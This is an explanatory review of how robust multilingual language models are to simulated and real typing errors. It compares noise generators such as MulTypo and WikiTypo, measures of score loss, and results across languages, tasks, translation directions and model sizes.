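# Robustness of language models to noisy text across languages and translation directions

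## Noise, robustness and low-resource languages: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and translate, and what they type often contains mistakes. Someone who means to ask "Which river flows through Vienna?" may type "Whcih rivr flows throuhg Vienna?" A person can read the second version almost as easily, and the answer is still the Danube. A model is robust to these errors if it answers both versions correctly. Models often fall short of this, by an amount that seems to depend on the language of the text.

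### Noise and the loss it causes

Noise means changes to an input text, such as typing errors, that still let a human reader recover the intended meaning. Some small changes fail this condition. In a question about which river Vienna is on, one wrong letter can turn "Vienna" into "Vienne", a French town on the Rhône, and a model that then answers "the Rhône" has read the question correctly. Similarly, if a 3 becomes a 4 in an arithmetic problem, nobody can tell that anything went wrong. Changes like these produce a different question, so a test that includes them measures something other than robustness.

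Researchers usually measure robustness on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or sentences with known answers. They run the model on the original text and obtain the clean score. Then they insert errors into the same items, run the model again and obtain the noisy score. The absolute drop is the difference in points:

absolute drop = clean score − noisy score

The relative drop is that loss as a share of the clean score:

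relative drop = (clean score − noisy score) ÷ clean score

The language in which a model appears more robust can depend on whether researchers report absolute or relative drops in accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% on clean questions to 72% on noisy ones in one language, and from 50% to 44% in another. The model looks less robust in the first language by absolute drop (8 points against 6), but less robust in the second by relative drop (12% against 10%).

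Both figures are averages, so they don't show how the answers to individual questions changed. A drop of 8 points may mean that 10 answers in every hundred went from right to wrong while 2 went from wrong to right. On a small test set, such changes can even produce a slight net gain. A question that the model gets wrong in both versions does not add to the drop, so a small drop means little without the clean score.

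### High-resource and low-resource languages

Models learn a language mainly from text written in it, and the supply is very uneven. A high-resource language has much digital text available for training models, and a low-resource language has little. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. It counts labelled datasets, in which people have added answers or annotations to the text, and uses the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. Class 5 has only seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, French and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, 88% of those sorted, with almost no labelled or unlabelled data. About a billion people speak a class 0 language.

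The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. Hindi has the third-highest number of speakers in the world but ranks 62nd by number of Wikipedia articles, according to Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues in *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025). They put Hindi at 0.197% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, and Bengali at 0.108%. The word counts published with *FineWeb2* (2025), a large collection of web text in languages other than English, show a similar pattern. The classes below are those of Joshi and colleagues; Hindi's comes from the version of their table in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

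| Language | Speakers, first and second language (millions) | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 133 | 262.3 | 5 |
| French | 334 | 220.7 | 5 |
| Russian | 210 | 588.6 | 4 |
| Hindi | 611 | 11.2 | 4 |
| Bengali | 274 | 6.2 | 3 |

Bengali has about twice as many speakers as German, yet the collection holds more than forty times as much German text. The gap depends partly on the settings in which people use each language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 research papers, lists several reasons researchers give for a shortage of data. Some languages are little used in schools, government or the media. Some Indigenous communities now use English or Spanish instead of their own languages for technology and chat. Some material exists only in formats that web crawlers cannot collect.

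The same review found no agreed definition of "low-resource". The most common criterion is a lack of data, but some papers use the number of native speakers or the absence of basic software tools. Researchers have applied the label to work on Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Japanese, according to *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021), which leaves it with little meaning of its own. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) explicitly object to the label for Bengali in *Script Fragmentation and Format*. They note that Bengali has several dedicated models and a large curated body of training text, but lacks a good set of tests. The term works best as a comparison. Bengali is low-resource compared with German but very well supplied compared with any language in class 0, so results for Bengali may not carry over to the languages with the least data.

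The text that exists in a language also differs from the text a particular model was trained on. A language's data share is the fraction of a model's training text in that language, and developers can raise or lower it. They count training text in units called tokens. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, include an estimated 84 billion tokens of Hindi, 77 billion of German, and 17 billion of Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino combined. For many models, nobody outside the company knows the mix. Vaidya and colleagues found information on training data for only 17 of the 28 models they identified as usable in Indian languages. Without that information, outsiders can only estimate a language's data share from the make-up of the web.

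### Tokens and the fragmentation rate

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser usually cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single byte. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the list of values that represents the token in its calculations. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokeniser may keep whole and another may split into "dog" and "s". Such differences come largely from the text developers used to build each vocabulary. Strings that are common in that text get their own tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. A misspelling such as "teh" can also get its own token if the text includes enough web pages that contain it.

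The fragmentation rate, which researchers usually call "fertility", is the average number of tokens per word that a tokeniser produces in a language. At a rate of 1, every word is a single token. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) compares seven tokenisers and reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss tokeniser has a rate of 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German. The much older GPT-2 tokeniser reaches 7.5 for Hindi. Newer vocabularies have narrowed such gaps but not closed them. For one widely used OpenAI tokeniser, *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports rates of 1.22 for English, 2.29 for the median African language in the study and 10.87 for N'Ko, a written standard for the Manding languages of West Africa.

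The fragmentation rate depends on both the language and the tokeniser. Bhowmik and colleagues found that the average Bengali word takes 7.9 tokens with Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser and 4.0 with Mistral's Tekken tokeniser. With three of the four vocabularies they examined, the average Bengali token covers less than one Unicode code point, the unit that represents a single letter or vowel sign, so the model often receives Bengali letters in fragments.

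This also affects how to interpret token counts for training text. K2-Horizon's training text contains 84 billion Hindi tokens and 77 billion German tokens. But most tokenisers split Hindi words into more pieces than German words, and if K2-Horizon's does too, the Hindi portion may well contain fewer words.

Tokens per word is usable only for languages that put spaces between words. It is undefined for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses tokens per character instead. The paper also gives one reason why fragmentation and data share tend to go together: developers generally build the tokeniser from the same text as the model, so a language that is rare in training also gets split into more, shorter tokens. If a model is fragile in such a language, either fragmentation or scarce training data could be the cause,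 and the two need to be separated.

### Translation directions and translation scores

A translation has a source language, in which the input is written, and a target language, in which the output should be written. Robustness tests add errors to the source text, so the errors are in English when the model translates from English into Bengali, and in Bengali when it translates from Bengali into English. Reversing the direction therefore changes both the language that contains the errors and the language the model has to write.

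Multiple-choice questions have one right answer, whereas a sentence has many acceptable translations. Human judges are the best authority on quality, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers mostly rely on automatic metrics. The most common is BLEU, which compares the output with a reference translation by a human. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. Writing these shares as p1 to p4,

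BLEU = length penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

with the result usually multiplied by 100. The length penalty lowers the score of output that is too short.

If the reference is "The committee will meet again on Friday" and the output is "The committee meets again on Friday", five of the output's six words match, as do three of its five two-word sequences and one of its four three-word sequences. None of its three four-word sequences matches, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Researchers therefore normally pool the counts over an entire test set before calculating BLEU.

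A second metric, chrF, applies the same idea to sequences of characters. It combines the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. In the example, "meets" earns most of the credit for "meet", where BLEU gives it none. chrF therefore penalizes languages with many word endings less than BLEU does. COMET, a learned metric, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It uses the source, the output and usually a reference to predict how a human would rate the output. It can give a high score to a correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. In a noise experiment, the researcher has to decide whether to give COMET the clean source or the noisy one.

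BLEU scores for different target languages are not directly comparable, because languages divide meaning among words differently. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I will have been programming", which is five words in English but could be a single word in a language with enough grammatical endings. An English output with one wrong word in that phrase can still match the other four, while any mistake in the one-word version loses the whole match.

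They trained 40 translation systems on the same sentences from the European Parliament, covering English and 20 other languages in both directions. Finnish to English scored 38.2 BLEU and English to Finnish 30.5, which makes translation into English look easier. They then measured how much the source sentence reduces a system's uncertainty about the translation, which accounts for some languages being harder to write than others, whatever the source. The reduction was 98.0 bits for English to Finnish and 92.1 for Finnish to English, so by this measure translation into Finnish looks easier. The result shows that comparing BLEU scores across target languages can be misleading, though it has no direct bearing on noise because the systems translated clean text.

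Drops in score are also hard to compare across languages. A three-point BLEU drop in translation into English does not represent the same amount of damage as a three-point drop in translation into Finnish. Dividing the drop by the score on clean text helps somewhat but does not solve the problem, because one wrong ending on a long Finnish word spoils a larger share of the sentence than one wrong word in English. The other metrics don't provide a common scale either, because chrF still depends on how the target language spells its words, and COMET depends on how well its network has learned each language.

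### The two claims

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports two general findings. The first is that models are generally more robust in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. With the same share of errors in the text, a model should lose less of its score on clean text in English or German than in Bengali. The second is that translation from English is more robust than translation into English, so errors in an English sentence should harm its Bengali translation less than errors in a Bengali sentence harm its English translation. The findings overlap because translation from English puts the errors in the language with the most training text. If the first finding holds, translation from English would have some advantage even if the direction of translation had no effect of its own.

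## How typing errors are simulated in different languages

Researchers usually add errors to a benchmark with a program that determines which words change and how badly. Zhao and colleagues wrote one called MulTypo for their experiments. It imitates finger slips on a physical keyboard in 12 languages: Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil.

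### The MulTypo algorithm

MulTypo takes a text, its language and a typo rate as input. It multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds the result to get the number of errors. It then inserts the errors one at a time, making three random choices for each.

1. It chooses a word. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typing errors.
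2. It chooses a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights in between rise in equal steps. This reflects evidence that people seldom mistype the start of a word.
3. It chooses an operation. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%. Insertions are rarer because Yukino Baba and Hisami Suzuki found them to be less common in a 2012 study of keystroke logs.

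In MulTypo, a replacement swaps a letter for the one immediately to its left or right in the same row of the language's keyboard. An insertion adds one of these neighbours after the letter. A transposition exchanges two adjacent characters, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, since such errors tend to occur when the typist mistimes the keystrokes of the two hands. MulTypo divides every keyboard into left and right halves, following the convention for English.

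Zhao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the sentence "One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely." It has ten words, so a typo rate of 10% gives one error. MulTypo leaves number words alone, which rules out "One". Of the nine remaining words, "instructions" has a chance of about 17% and "of" about 7%. Within "instructions", the second letter has a chance of about 6% and the last about 12%. If MulTypo chooses the sixth letter, u, the possible results are:

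| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement | instryctions, instrictions |
| Deletion | instrctions |
| Transposition | instrcutions |
| Insertion | instruyctions, instruictions |

MulTypo can make the transposition because the right hand types u and the left hand types c. It could not swap the s and t earlier in the word, because the left hand types both. It also treats the space after a word as a character, so the German "der Teile" can become "de rTeile".

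At a typo rate of 40%, the same sentence receives four errors. MulTypo halves a word's sampling weight after each error in it. This spreads the errors out, but a word can still receive two, so the share of words with an error can be lower than the typo rate. MulTypo also prevents a new error from undoing an earlier one.

MulTypo keeps arithmetic problems intact by skipping any word that contains a digit or number word from a list for that language. It therefore also skips some unrelated words, such as "money" (which contains "one"), "often" ("ten") and the French "famille" ("mille", thousand). The total number of errors stays the same, so the other words receive more of them.

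The research group has published the program as a package, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*. The package can also use neighbouring keys above and below the intended one, and users can change the probabilities of the four operations. Two studies that use MulTypo at a 10% typo rate may therefore add different noise.

### Whether the errors look human

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people found the errors natural. For each language, they added errors to 15 sentences with MulTypo and to another 15 with a random method that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout. Each set had five sentences at each typo rate (10%, 40% and 70%). At least 15 people per language then judged each sentence natural or unnatural. The table gives the average number of sentences, out of 15, that they judged natural.

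| Language | MulTypo | Random | Raters with only basic knowledge of the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0 | 4.8 | 0 of 28 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 6.7 | 5 of 15 |
| German | 8.9 | 5.3 | 2 of 15 |
| Bengali | 8.9 | 6.2 | 8 of 15 |
| Georgian | 8.9 | 7.3 | 9 of 15 |
| Tamil | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3 of 15 |
| Arabic | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4 of 15 |

MulTypo did significantly better than the random method in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic, the random method did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the sentences under the same instructions, and MulTypo again did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

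This is good evidence that keyboard layout makes simulated errors more believable, but weaker evidence that they match real ones, because the raters saw no sentences with real typing errors for comparison. More than half of the raters for Bengali, Georgian and Armenian had only a basic knowledge of the language, so they may not have been able to judge how its users mistype. The low figures for Arabic and Tamil also complicate comparisons between languages. If a model's performance drops more in Arabic than in English, some of the difference could come from less realistic errors.

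### Errors taken from Wikipedia edits

Another approach is to collect errors people have actually made. Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its articles, so researchers can compare a misspelt word with an editor's correction. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) compared sentences from consecutive versions and kept pairs that differed by only a few words. They used these pairs to build a dictionary of the errors found for each correct word and how often each error occurs. A program can then replace correct words in a benchmark with errors from the dictionary, choosing common errors more often.

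Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built a similar dictionary, WikiTypo, for six languages. They searched 320,000 pages for pairs of removed and added words that differed by a single character and were each at least two characters long. The number of entries ranges from 3,300 for Hindi to 15,000 for German.

The one-character rule filters out most changes of fact or wording, but it lets through pairs in which both words are correct. One German example turns "hören" (to hear) into "hörten" (heard). The dictionary of Cooper Stickland and colleagues also contains such pairs. Its most frequent "error" for the Spanish word "de" (of) is "del" (of the), which accounts for 52% of cases. Many of these edits probably corrected grammar or rephrased a sentence, and adding them to a benchmark can change what a question means.

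Dictionaries also work poorly for names, which Wikipedia editors seldom need to correct. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues instead used a keyboard simulator for a test in which models had to find names in short texts.

### Three kinds of noise compared

Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo, their random method and WikiTypo on gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. They used four languages (English, German, French and Hindi) and five benchmarks. XNLI asks whether one statement follows from another, Belebele tests reading comprehension, and MMMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. MGSM contains school mathematics problems, and FLORES-200 tests translation, scored here with BLEU. These are the scores at a typo rate of 70%:

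| Benchmark | Random | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Belebele | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| MMMLU | 30.6 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| MGSM | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| FLORES-200 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

The gap is largest on MGSM, where the model solved more than three times as many problems with MulTypo's errors as with random ones. At a typo rate of 10%, the differences were much smaller. The model scored 53.8 on MGSM with MulTypo, 53.3 with WikiTypo and 46.9 with random errors, and its translation scores were almost the same with all three. MulTypo was usually the mildest method, since the model scored highest with it in 12 of the 15 combinations of benchmark and typo rate, although Zhao and colleagues describe its effect as generally between those of the other two.

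They suggest that models cope better with realistic errors because they have seen similar ones in their training text. This is plausible, but the other methods may also have done more damage to the meaning. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, and the paper does not say whether the other two methods do. Zhao and colleagues point out that WikiTypo also replaces some words with others that have different meanings. If the other methods changed numbers, that would help explain the wide gap on MGSM, though probably not all of it. In a second comparison, with the model Qwen3-4B, random errors did significantly more harm than MulTypo's at every typo rate, both on MGSM and on Belebele, a reading comprehension test that depends much less on exact numbers.

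A typo rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the typos were generated. Two studies that both use a 40% rate may get different results because they test different models or languages, or only because they generate typos differently.

### Other ways to make noisy text

The simplest generators change each character independently with a fixed probability. They need no keyboard layout or dictionary, so they work in any language, but they damage a larger share of words in languages with long words. If each character has a 2% chance of changing, a five-letter word has about a 10% chance of containing an error and a ten-letter word about 18%.

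A language model can also write the errors. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, asked GPT-4o to make small changes to English test items, including added, missing and swapped letters. For the classification tasks, human annotators then answered the changed items without seeing the original answers. This checks that a reader can still recover the meaning, which studies that generate errors automatically assume. The human check is expensive, and *FLUKE* has only about 100 changed items for each type of change in each task.

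Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, used human-corrected texts to estimate how often different errors occur. These texts give some idea of how much noise is realistic. Errors affected 4.7% of words in essays by native English students, 5.8% in essays by native Czech students, 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. These counts include grammar and punctuation as well as spelling, so typing errors alone would be rarer. Typo rates of 40% and 70% are useful for stress tests, but few users make that many typos.

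Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. The MGSM scores seem to contradict this, because they vary widely at the same typo rate. However, Náplava and colleagues compared only mixtures taken from corrected human writing, with errors in up to 30% of words, and did not test arithmetic. Their conclusion may not extend to random changes in problems where a single digit matters.

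Native speakers can supply errors that a general program would miss. For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues had native speakers write altered versions of 40 simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Some of the Turkish versions imitate typing on an English keyboard, where "ş" becomes "s". Some of the Farsi versions add or omit optional vowel marks, and others use Latin letters. These changes are realistic, but they differ by language, so researchers cannot easily match the amount of noise across languages.

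*Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation* (Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky, 2024) imitates dialects by altering sounds, word endings and whole words to create artificial relatives of Hindi, Arabic, German and other languages. These changes are consistent, unlike typing errors. In one Spanish sentence, for example, both instances of "que" become "cue". A reader can learn such a pattern and apply it to the rest of the text, but can't predict one typing error from another, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of typos.

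Their way of measuring the loss is useful for noise of any kind. The chance-corrected drop divides the loss by the clean score's margin above random guessing:

chance-corrected drop = (clean score − noisy score) ÷ (clean score − score from guessing)

XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. A model whose accuracy falls from 73% to 53% has lost 20 of the 40 points it had above guessing, a chance-corrected drop of 50%. The relative drop, measured against the full 73%, is 27%.

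### What keyboard simulation leaves out

MulTypo covers only physical keyboards. People make different errors on phones, where autocorrect removes many misspellings but can replace an unfamiliar name or a mistyped word with a correctly spelled word the user did not intend. The resulting text looks clean and may be harder to understand than text with an obvious typo.

The program also leaves out Chinese, because people usually type the pronunciation of a Chinese word in Latin letters (Pinyin) and then choose the characters from a list. They may mistype the Pinyin or choose the wrong characters. Cooper Stickland and colleagues give the example of 洛杉机 written instead of 洛杉矶 (Los Angeles). The last characters, 机 and 矶, are both pronounced *jī* but are not neighbours on any keyboard. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulating errors in both the Pinyin and the choice of characters.

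Some common departures from standard spelling are deliberate. Náplava and colleagues note, for example, that Czech users often choose to leave out accents in informal writing. A simulator of finger slips will rarely produce a text with all its accents missing, although a language model may encounter many such texts.

### Why the same typo rate is not the same dose

To compare robustness across languages, researchers need to do equal damage to the text in each. A common typo rate does not guarantee this, partly because languages use different numbers of words for the same content. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues report these figures for the XNLI test set, which has the same 5,010 items in every language:

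| Language | Words | WikiTypo entries | Errors inserted | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 137,850 | 9,370 | 19,269 | 14 |
| German | 135,213 | 15,000 | 16,999 | 13 |
| Hindi | 159,243 | 3,300 | 14,701 | 9 |
| Turkish | 104,793 | 4,060 | 16,211 | 15 |

The Hindi version has 52% more words than the Turkish one. A generator that adds one error for every ten words would put about 15,900 errors into the Hindi version and 10,500 into the Turkish. But each Turkish word carries more meaning, so the reader may lose more when one is damaged. It is not obvious which version would be harder to read.

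The table also shows the effect of uneven dictionary coverage. The program used the same settings for all languages, with a target of changing 20% of words and a limit of four errors per sentence. But it can only change words that are in the dictionary, and Hindi received 9 errors per 100 words against 14 in English. Coverage of common words probably matters more than the number of entries, since Turkish has few entries but the highest error rate. The ranking also depends on the unit, since Turkish received the most errors per word but English received the most per test item.

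Word length creates a similar problem. People should make more errors per word in a language with long words, because each keystroke is a chance to slip, but a fixed typo rate per word ignores this. It also treats an error in a two-letter word like one in a twelve-letter word, although the reader has many more correct letters from which to identify the longer word. Rounding adds a distortion in short texts. At a typo rate of 10%, MulTypo adds no errors to a four-word text and one to a six-word text, so a short question may get no typos in a language that needs fewer words to express it.

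In some writing systems it is unclear what counts as one character. Hindi writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant and joins some consonants together. The word स्कूल (school) looks like two groups of letters but has five Unicode code points, including an invisible one that joins the first two consonants. A program that edits code points can split the first group by deleting that joiner, or turn दिल (heart) into दल (group) by deleting the vowel sign. MulTypo's rule against changing the first letter would probably not protect this vowel sign, because it is the second code point, even though it belongs to the first syllable.

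Researchers can also use human judgement to choose the error rate. Cooper Stickland and colleagues asked language experts to imagine a hurried or careless user looking for flight information, and to rate sentences with errors in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words. The highest rate at which the experts found about 95% of sentences realistic was 20% for German, 10% for French and Spanish, and 5% for Hindi. Chinese and Japanese did not meet this standard, and the researchers dropped both from their tests. These limits are rough because they depend on the quality of each dictionary and on a small number of sentences. By these estimates, a typo rate of 10% would be half the realistic maximum for German and twice the maximum for Hindi. If a model's performance then drops more in Hindi, part of the reason may be that the error rate is unrealistically high for that language.

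## Experiments in which high-resource languages lose less

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 models that anyone can download: nine base models, which continue a text, and their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. The models come from three families, each in three sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training): Google's Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion), Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion). Gemma and Qwen were trained on text in many languages, and OLMo mostly on English text.

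The tasks were the same five as in the comparison of noise types: XNLI (inference), Belebele (reading comprehension), MMMLU (exam questions), MGSM (school mathematics) and FLORES-200 (translation). Most had 900 to 1,000 items per language, but MGSM had at most 250. The typo rates were 10%, 40% and 70%.

Each prompt contained three worked examples before the question. MulTypo added errors to the question and the examples, but left the examples' answers and the task instructions clean. The model therefore received more text with errors than it would if a user made a few typos in one message, though the examples may also have prepared it for errors in the question.

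### Results by language

The table gives average scores across tasks on clean text and at a typo rate of 10%. The relative drop is in brackets, where a negative value means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 (−2.0%) | 62.3 → 58.8 (5.6%) | 57.5 → 55.8 (3.0%) |
| German | 53.0 → 52.2 (1.5%) | 52.9 → 50.8 (4.0%) | 40.9 → 38.3 (6.4%) |
| French | 53.6 → 52.1 (2.8%) | 54.8 → 53.0 (3.3%) | 46.3 → 43.4 (6.3%) |
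| Greek | 55.3 → 55.4 (−0.2%) | 47.6 → 44.5 (6.5%) | 39.1 → 37.1 (5.1%) |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 (11.9%) | 55.0 → 52.4 (4.7%) | 41.9 → 35.3 (15.8%) |
| Arabic | 51.3 → 46.3 (9.7%) | 47.2 → 44.6 (5.5%) | 30.6 → 28.5 (6.9%) |
| Hindi | 45.6 → 41.3 (9.4%) | 41.0 → 36.9 (10.0%) | 26.9 → 24.6 (8.6%) |
| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 (10.6%) | 38.3 → 31.6 (17.5%) | 20.3 → 19.1 (5.9%) |

The comparison leaves out Armenian, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil because only Belebele and FLORES-200 cover them. These are probably among the languages in which the models had the least training text.

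Hindi and Bengali most clearly support the claim that low-resource languages lose more. Hindi loses more than English, German and French in every model family. Bengali does too in Gemma and Qwen, but it loses only 5.9% in OLMo, where its clean score is so low that it had little room to drop. Averaged over the three families, the relative drop is 2.2% for English, about 4% for Greek, German and French, 7.4% for Arabic, 9.3% for Hindi, 10.8% for Russian and 11.3% for Bengali.

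Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages. This is true of Gemma and OLMo, where English does best, but not of Qwen, where French, German, Russian and Arabic all have smaller relative drops, although the difference between Arabic and English is only a tenth of a percentage point. Qwen's absolute drop in English is 3.5 points, larger than in any other language except Hindi and Bengali.

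Gemma's gain in English is probably due to chance or to a side effect of the test, such as the form in which the model gives its answers, because typing errors do not make questions easier to understand. Gemma's score on clean English text also looks low. It is 5.9 points below Qwen's, although Gemma beats Qwen on clean text in six of the other seven languages. If something other than comprehension lowers the clean score, English will seem more robust than it is.

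### Russian, Greek and familiar scripts

The amount of data alone does not explain the results for Russian. FineWeb2 contains more than twice as many words of Russian as of German, but Gemma loses 11.9% in Russian and 1.5% in German. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is most robust when a language has plenty of data and a familiar script, such as the Latin alphabet. That would explain why Russian, which uses Cyrillic, does worse than German and French in all three model families.

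Greek seems to contradict this. Although it has its own alphabet, Gemma loses nothing in Greek, and OLMo loses less there than in German or French. However, the Greek average covers only XNLI, Belebele and FLORES-200, and leaves out mathematics, where typing errors do a lot of damage.

Languages tested on different tasks can show different average losses even when typing errors harm them equally. Suppose that errors lower every language's score by 10 points in mathematics and 2 points on every other task. German, which has all five tasks, would lose 3.6 points on average. Greek, which has no mathematics task, would lose 2.0. Russian has no MMMLU and Bengali has no XNLI, so each would lose 4.0.

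Differences of this size cannot explain Gemma's Russian result. If every task has the same weight, Gemma's losses add up to about 4 points over five tasks in German and about 27 points over four tasks in Russian. The averages do not show whether the Russian loss is spread across the tasks or comes mainly from one.

Qwen's performance drops slightly less in Russian and Arabic than in English, which is further evidence against the script explanation. Script is also hard to separate from the amount of training data, because the only MulTypo languages in Latin script are English, German and French, which are all in the highest resource class. A better test would include low-resource languages in Latin script.

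Mathematics scores also differ between languages for reasons that have little to do with reading. Zhao and colleagues limited MGSM answers to 200 tokens. Solutions in languages with high fragmentation rates use more tokens, so the model may hit the limit before it reaches the answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of how translation errors and evaluation details distort multilingual results, found that GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English, while models did quite well in Russian. When a faulty translation makes questions unanswerable, the absolute drop shrinks, but the relative drop changes less because the clean score is lower too.

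### Mathematics and inference

At low typo rates, inference holds up much better than mathematics. With errors in 10% of words, Qwen's XNLI score hardly changed, and OLMo lost less than 10 points on XNLI even at 70%. On MGSM, Qwen fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a typo rate of 70%. A word misread early in a solution can make every later step wrong, and Zhao and colleagues think that errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than simple classification.

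The contrast is weaker after accounting for random guessing. The table gives gemma-3-4b-it's scores with MulTypo's errors, from the comparison of noise types. The last column shows the share of its margin above guessing that the model lost as the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%.

| Task | 10% | 40% | 70% | Score from guessing | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 56% |
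| MMMLU | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 66% |
| Belebele | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 25.0 | 29% |
| MGSM | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | about 0 | 28% |

The model loses slightly fewer points on XNLI than on MGSM (12.6 against 15.0). But heavy noise removes over half of its above-chance score on XNLI, which tests inference, and just over a quarter on MGSM, which tests mathematics. Although these figures come from one small model, they suggest that inference looks robust partly because its scores cannot fall very far before reaching chance.

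Tests in English show a similar ranking of tasks for a much larger model. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard errors to benchmarks for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and other models. Scores fell most on school mathematics and least on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, though guessing alone earns about 50% on BoolQ. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, it lost 14.7 points on average, the most of any frontier system in the study. Longer reasoning did not help the model recover from the errors.

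Zhao and colleagues also tested models on harder mathematics, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 papers of AIME, an American competition for strong school students, in English, German, French, Russian and Bengali. Models are less likely to have seen these problems in training than the MGSM problems. The three sizes of Qwen3 lost accuracy in nearly every language as the typo rate rose, though the larger models lost less. Accuracy was more stable in English, German and French than in Russian and especially Bengali, most clearly at high typo rates.

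This agrees with the main results for Bengali, but not with those for Russian, where Qwen lost less than it did in English at a typo rate of 10%. The harder problems or higher typo rates may have exposed a weakness in Russian. The difference could also be due to chance, since each answer is worth 1.7 points in a set of 60. MulTypo also does not protect the letters in formulas, so an error in the name of a point or an angle can change an AIME problem in a way that readers cannot easily correct.

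### Model size, instruction tuning and examples

Larger models generally lost a smaller share of their score. Among instruction-tuned Gemma models at a typo rate of 10%, the relative drop was 9.9% for the smallest, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. For OLMo, the drop shrank from 9.5% to under 5% as model size increased. Qwen showed no such trend, with drops of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest.

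Gemma's figures correspond to absolute drops of about 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3 points. The largest model lost about as many points as the smallest, but it scored 61 on clean text, compared with 24 for the smallest. Correcting for chance would probably favour the largest model even more, because the smallest scores only slightly above chance on the multiple-choice tasks.

Model size has a less regular effect in other studies. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the word in a Bengali news sentence that signals an event, such as a flood, and to name the type of event. They then added simulated spelling errors to between 10% and 40% of the words in 816 sentences. They measured performance with macro-F1, which reflects both missed events and false alarms and gives each of the 40 event types equal weight. With definitions of the event types in the prompt, a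 Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 3.0 points on average, less than half the 6.3 points lost by one with 1 billion. Size made very little difference for Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, which lost 7.2 and 6.9 points with the definitions and 4.6 each without them.

*LANTERN* (2026) also concludes that robustness to typing errors does not necessarily increase with model size. One of its examples is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions, with typos than without them. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a small model gets so many of these questions wrong on clean text that chance differences in its score can easily outweigh the harm from typos.

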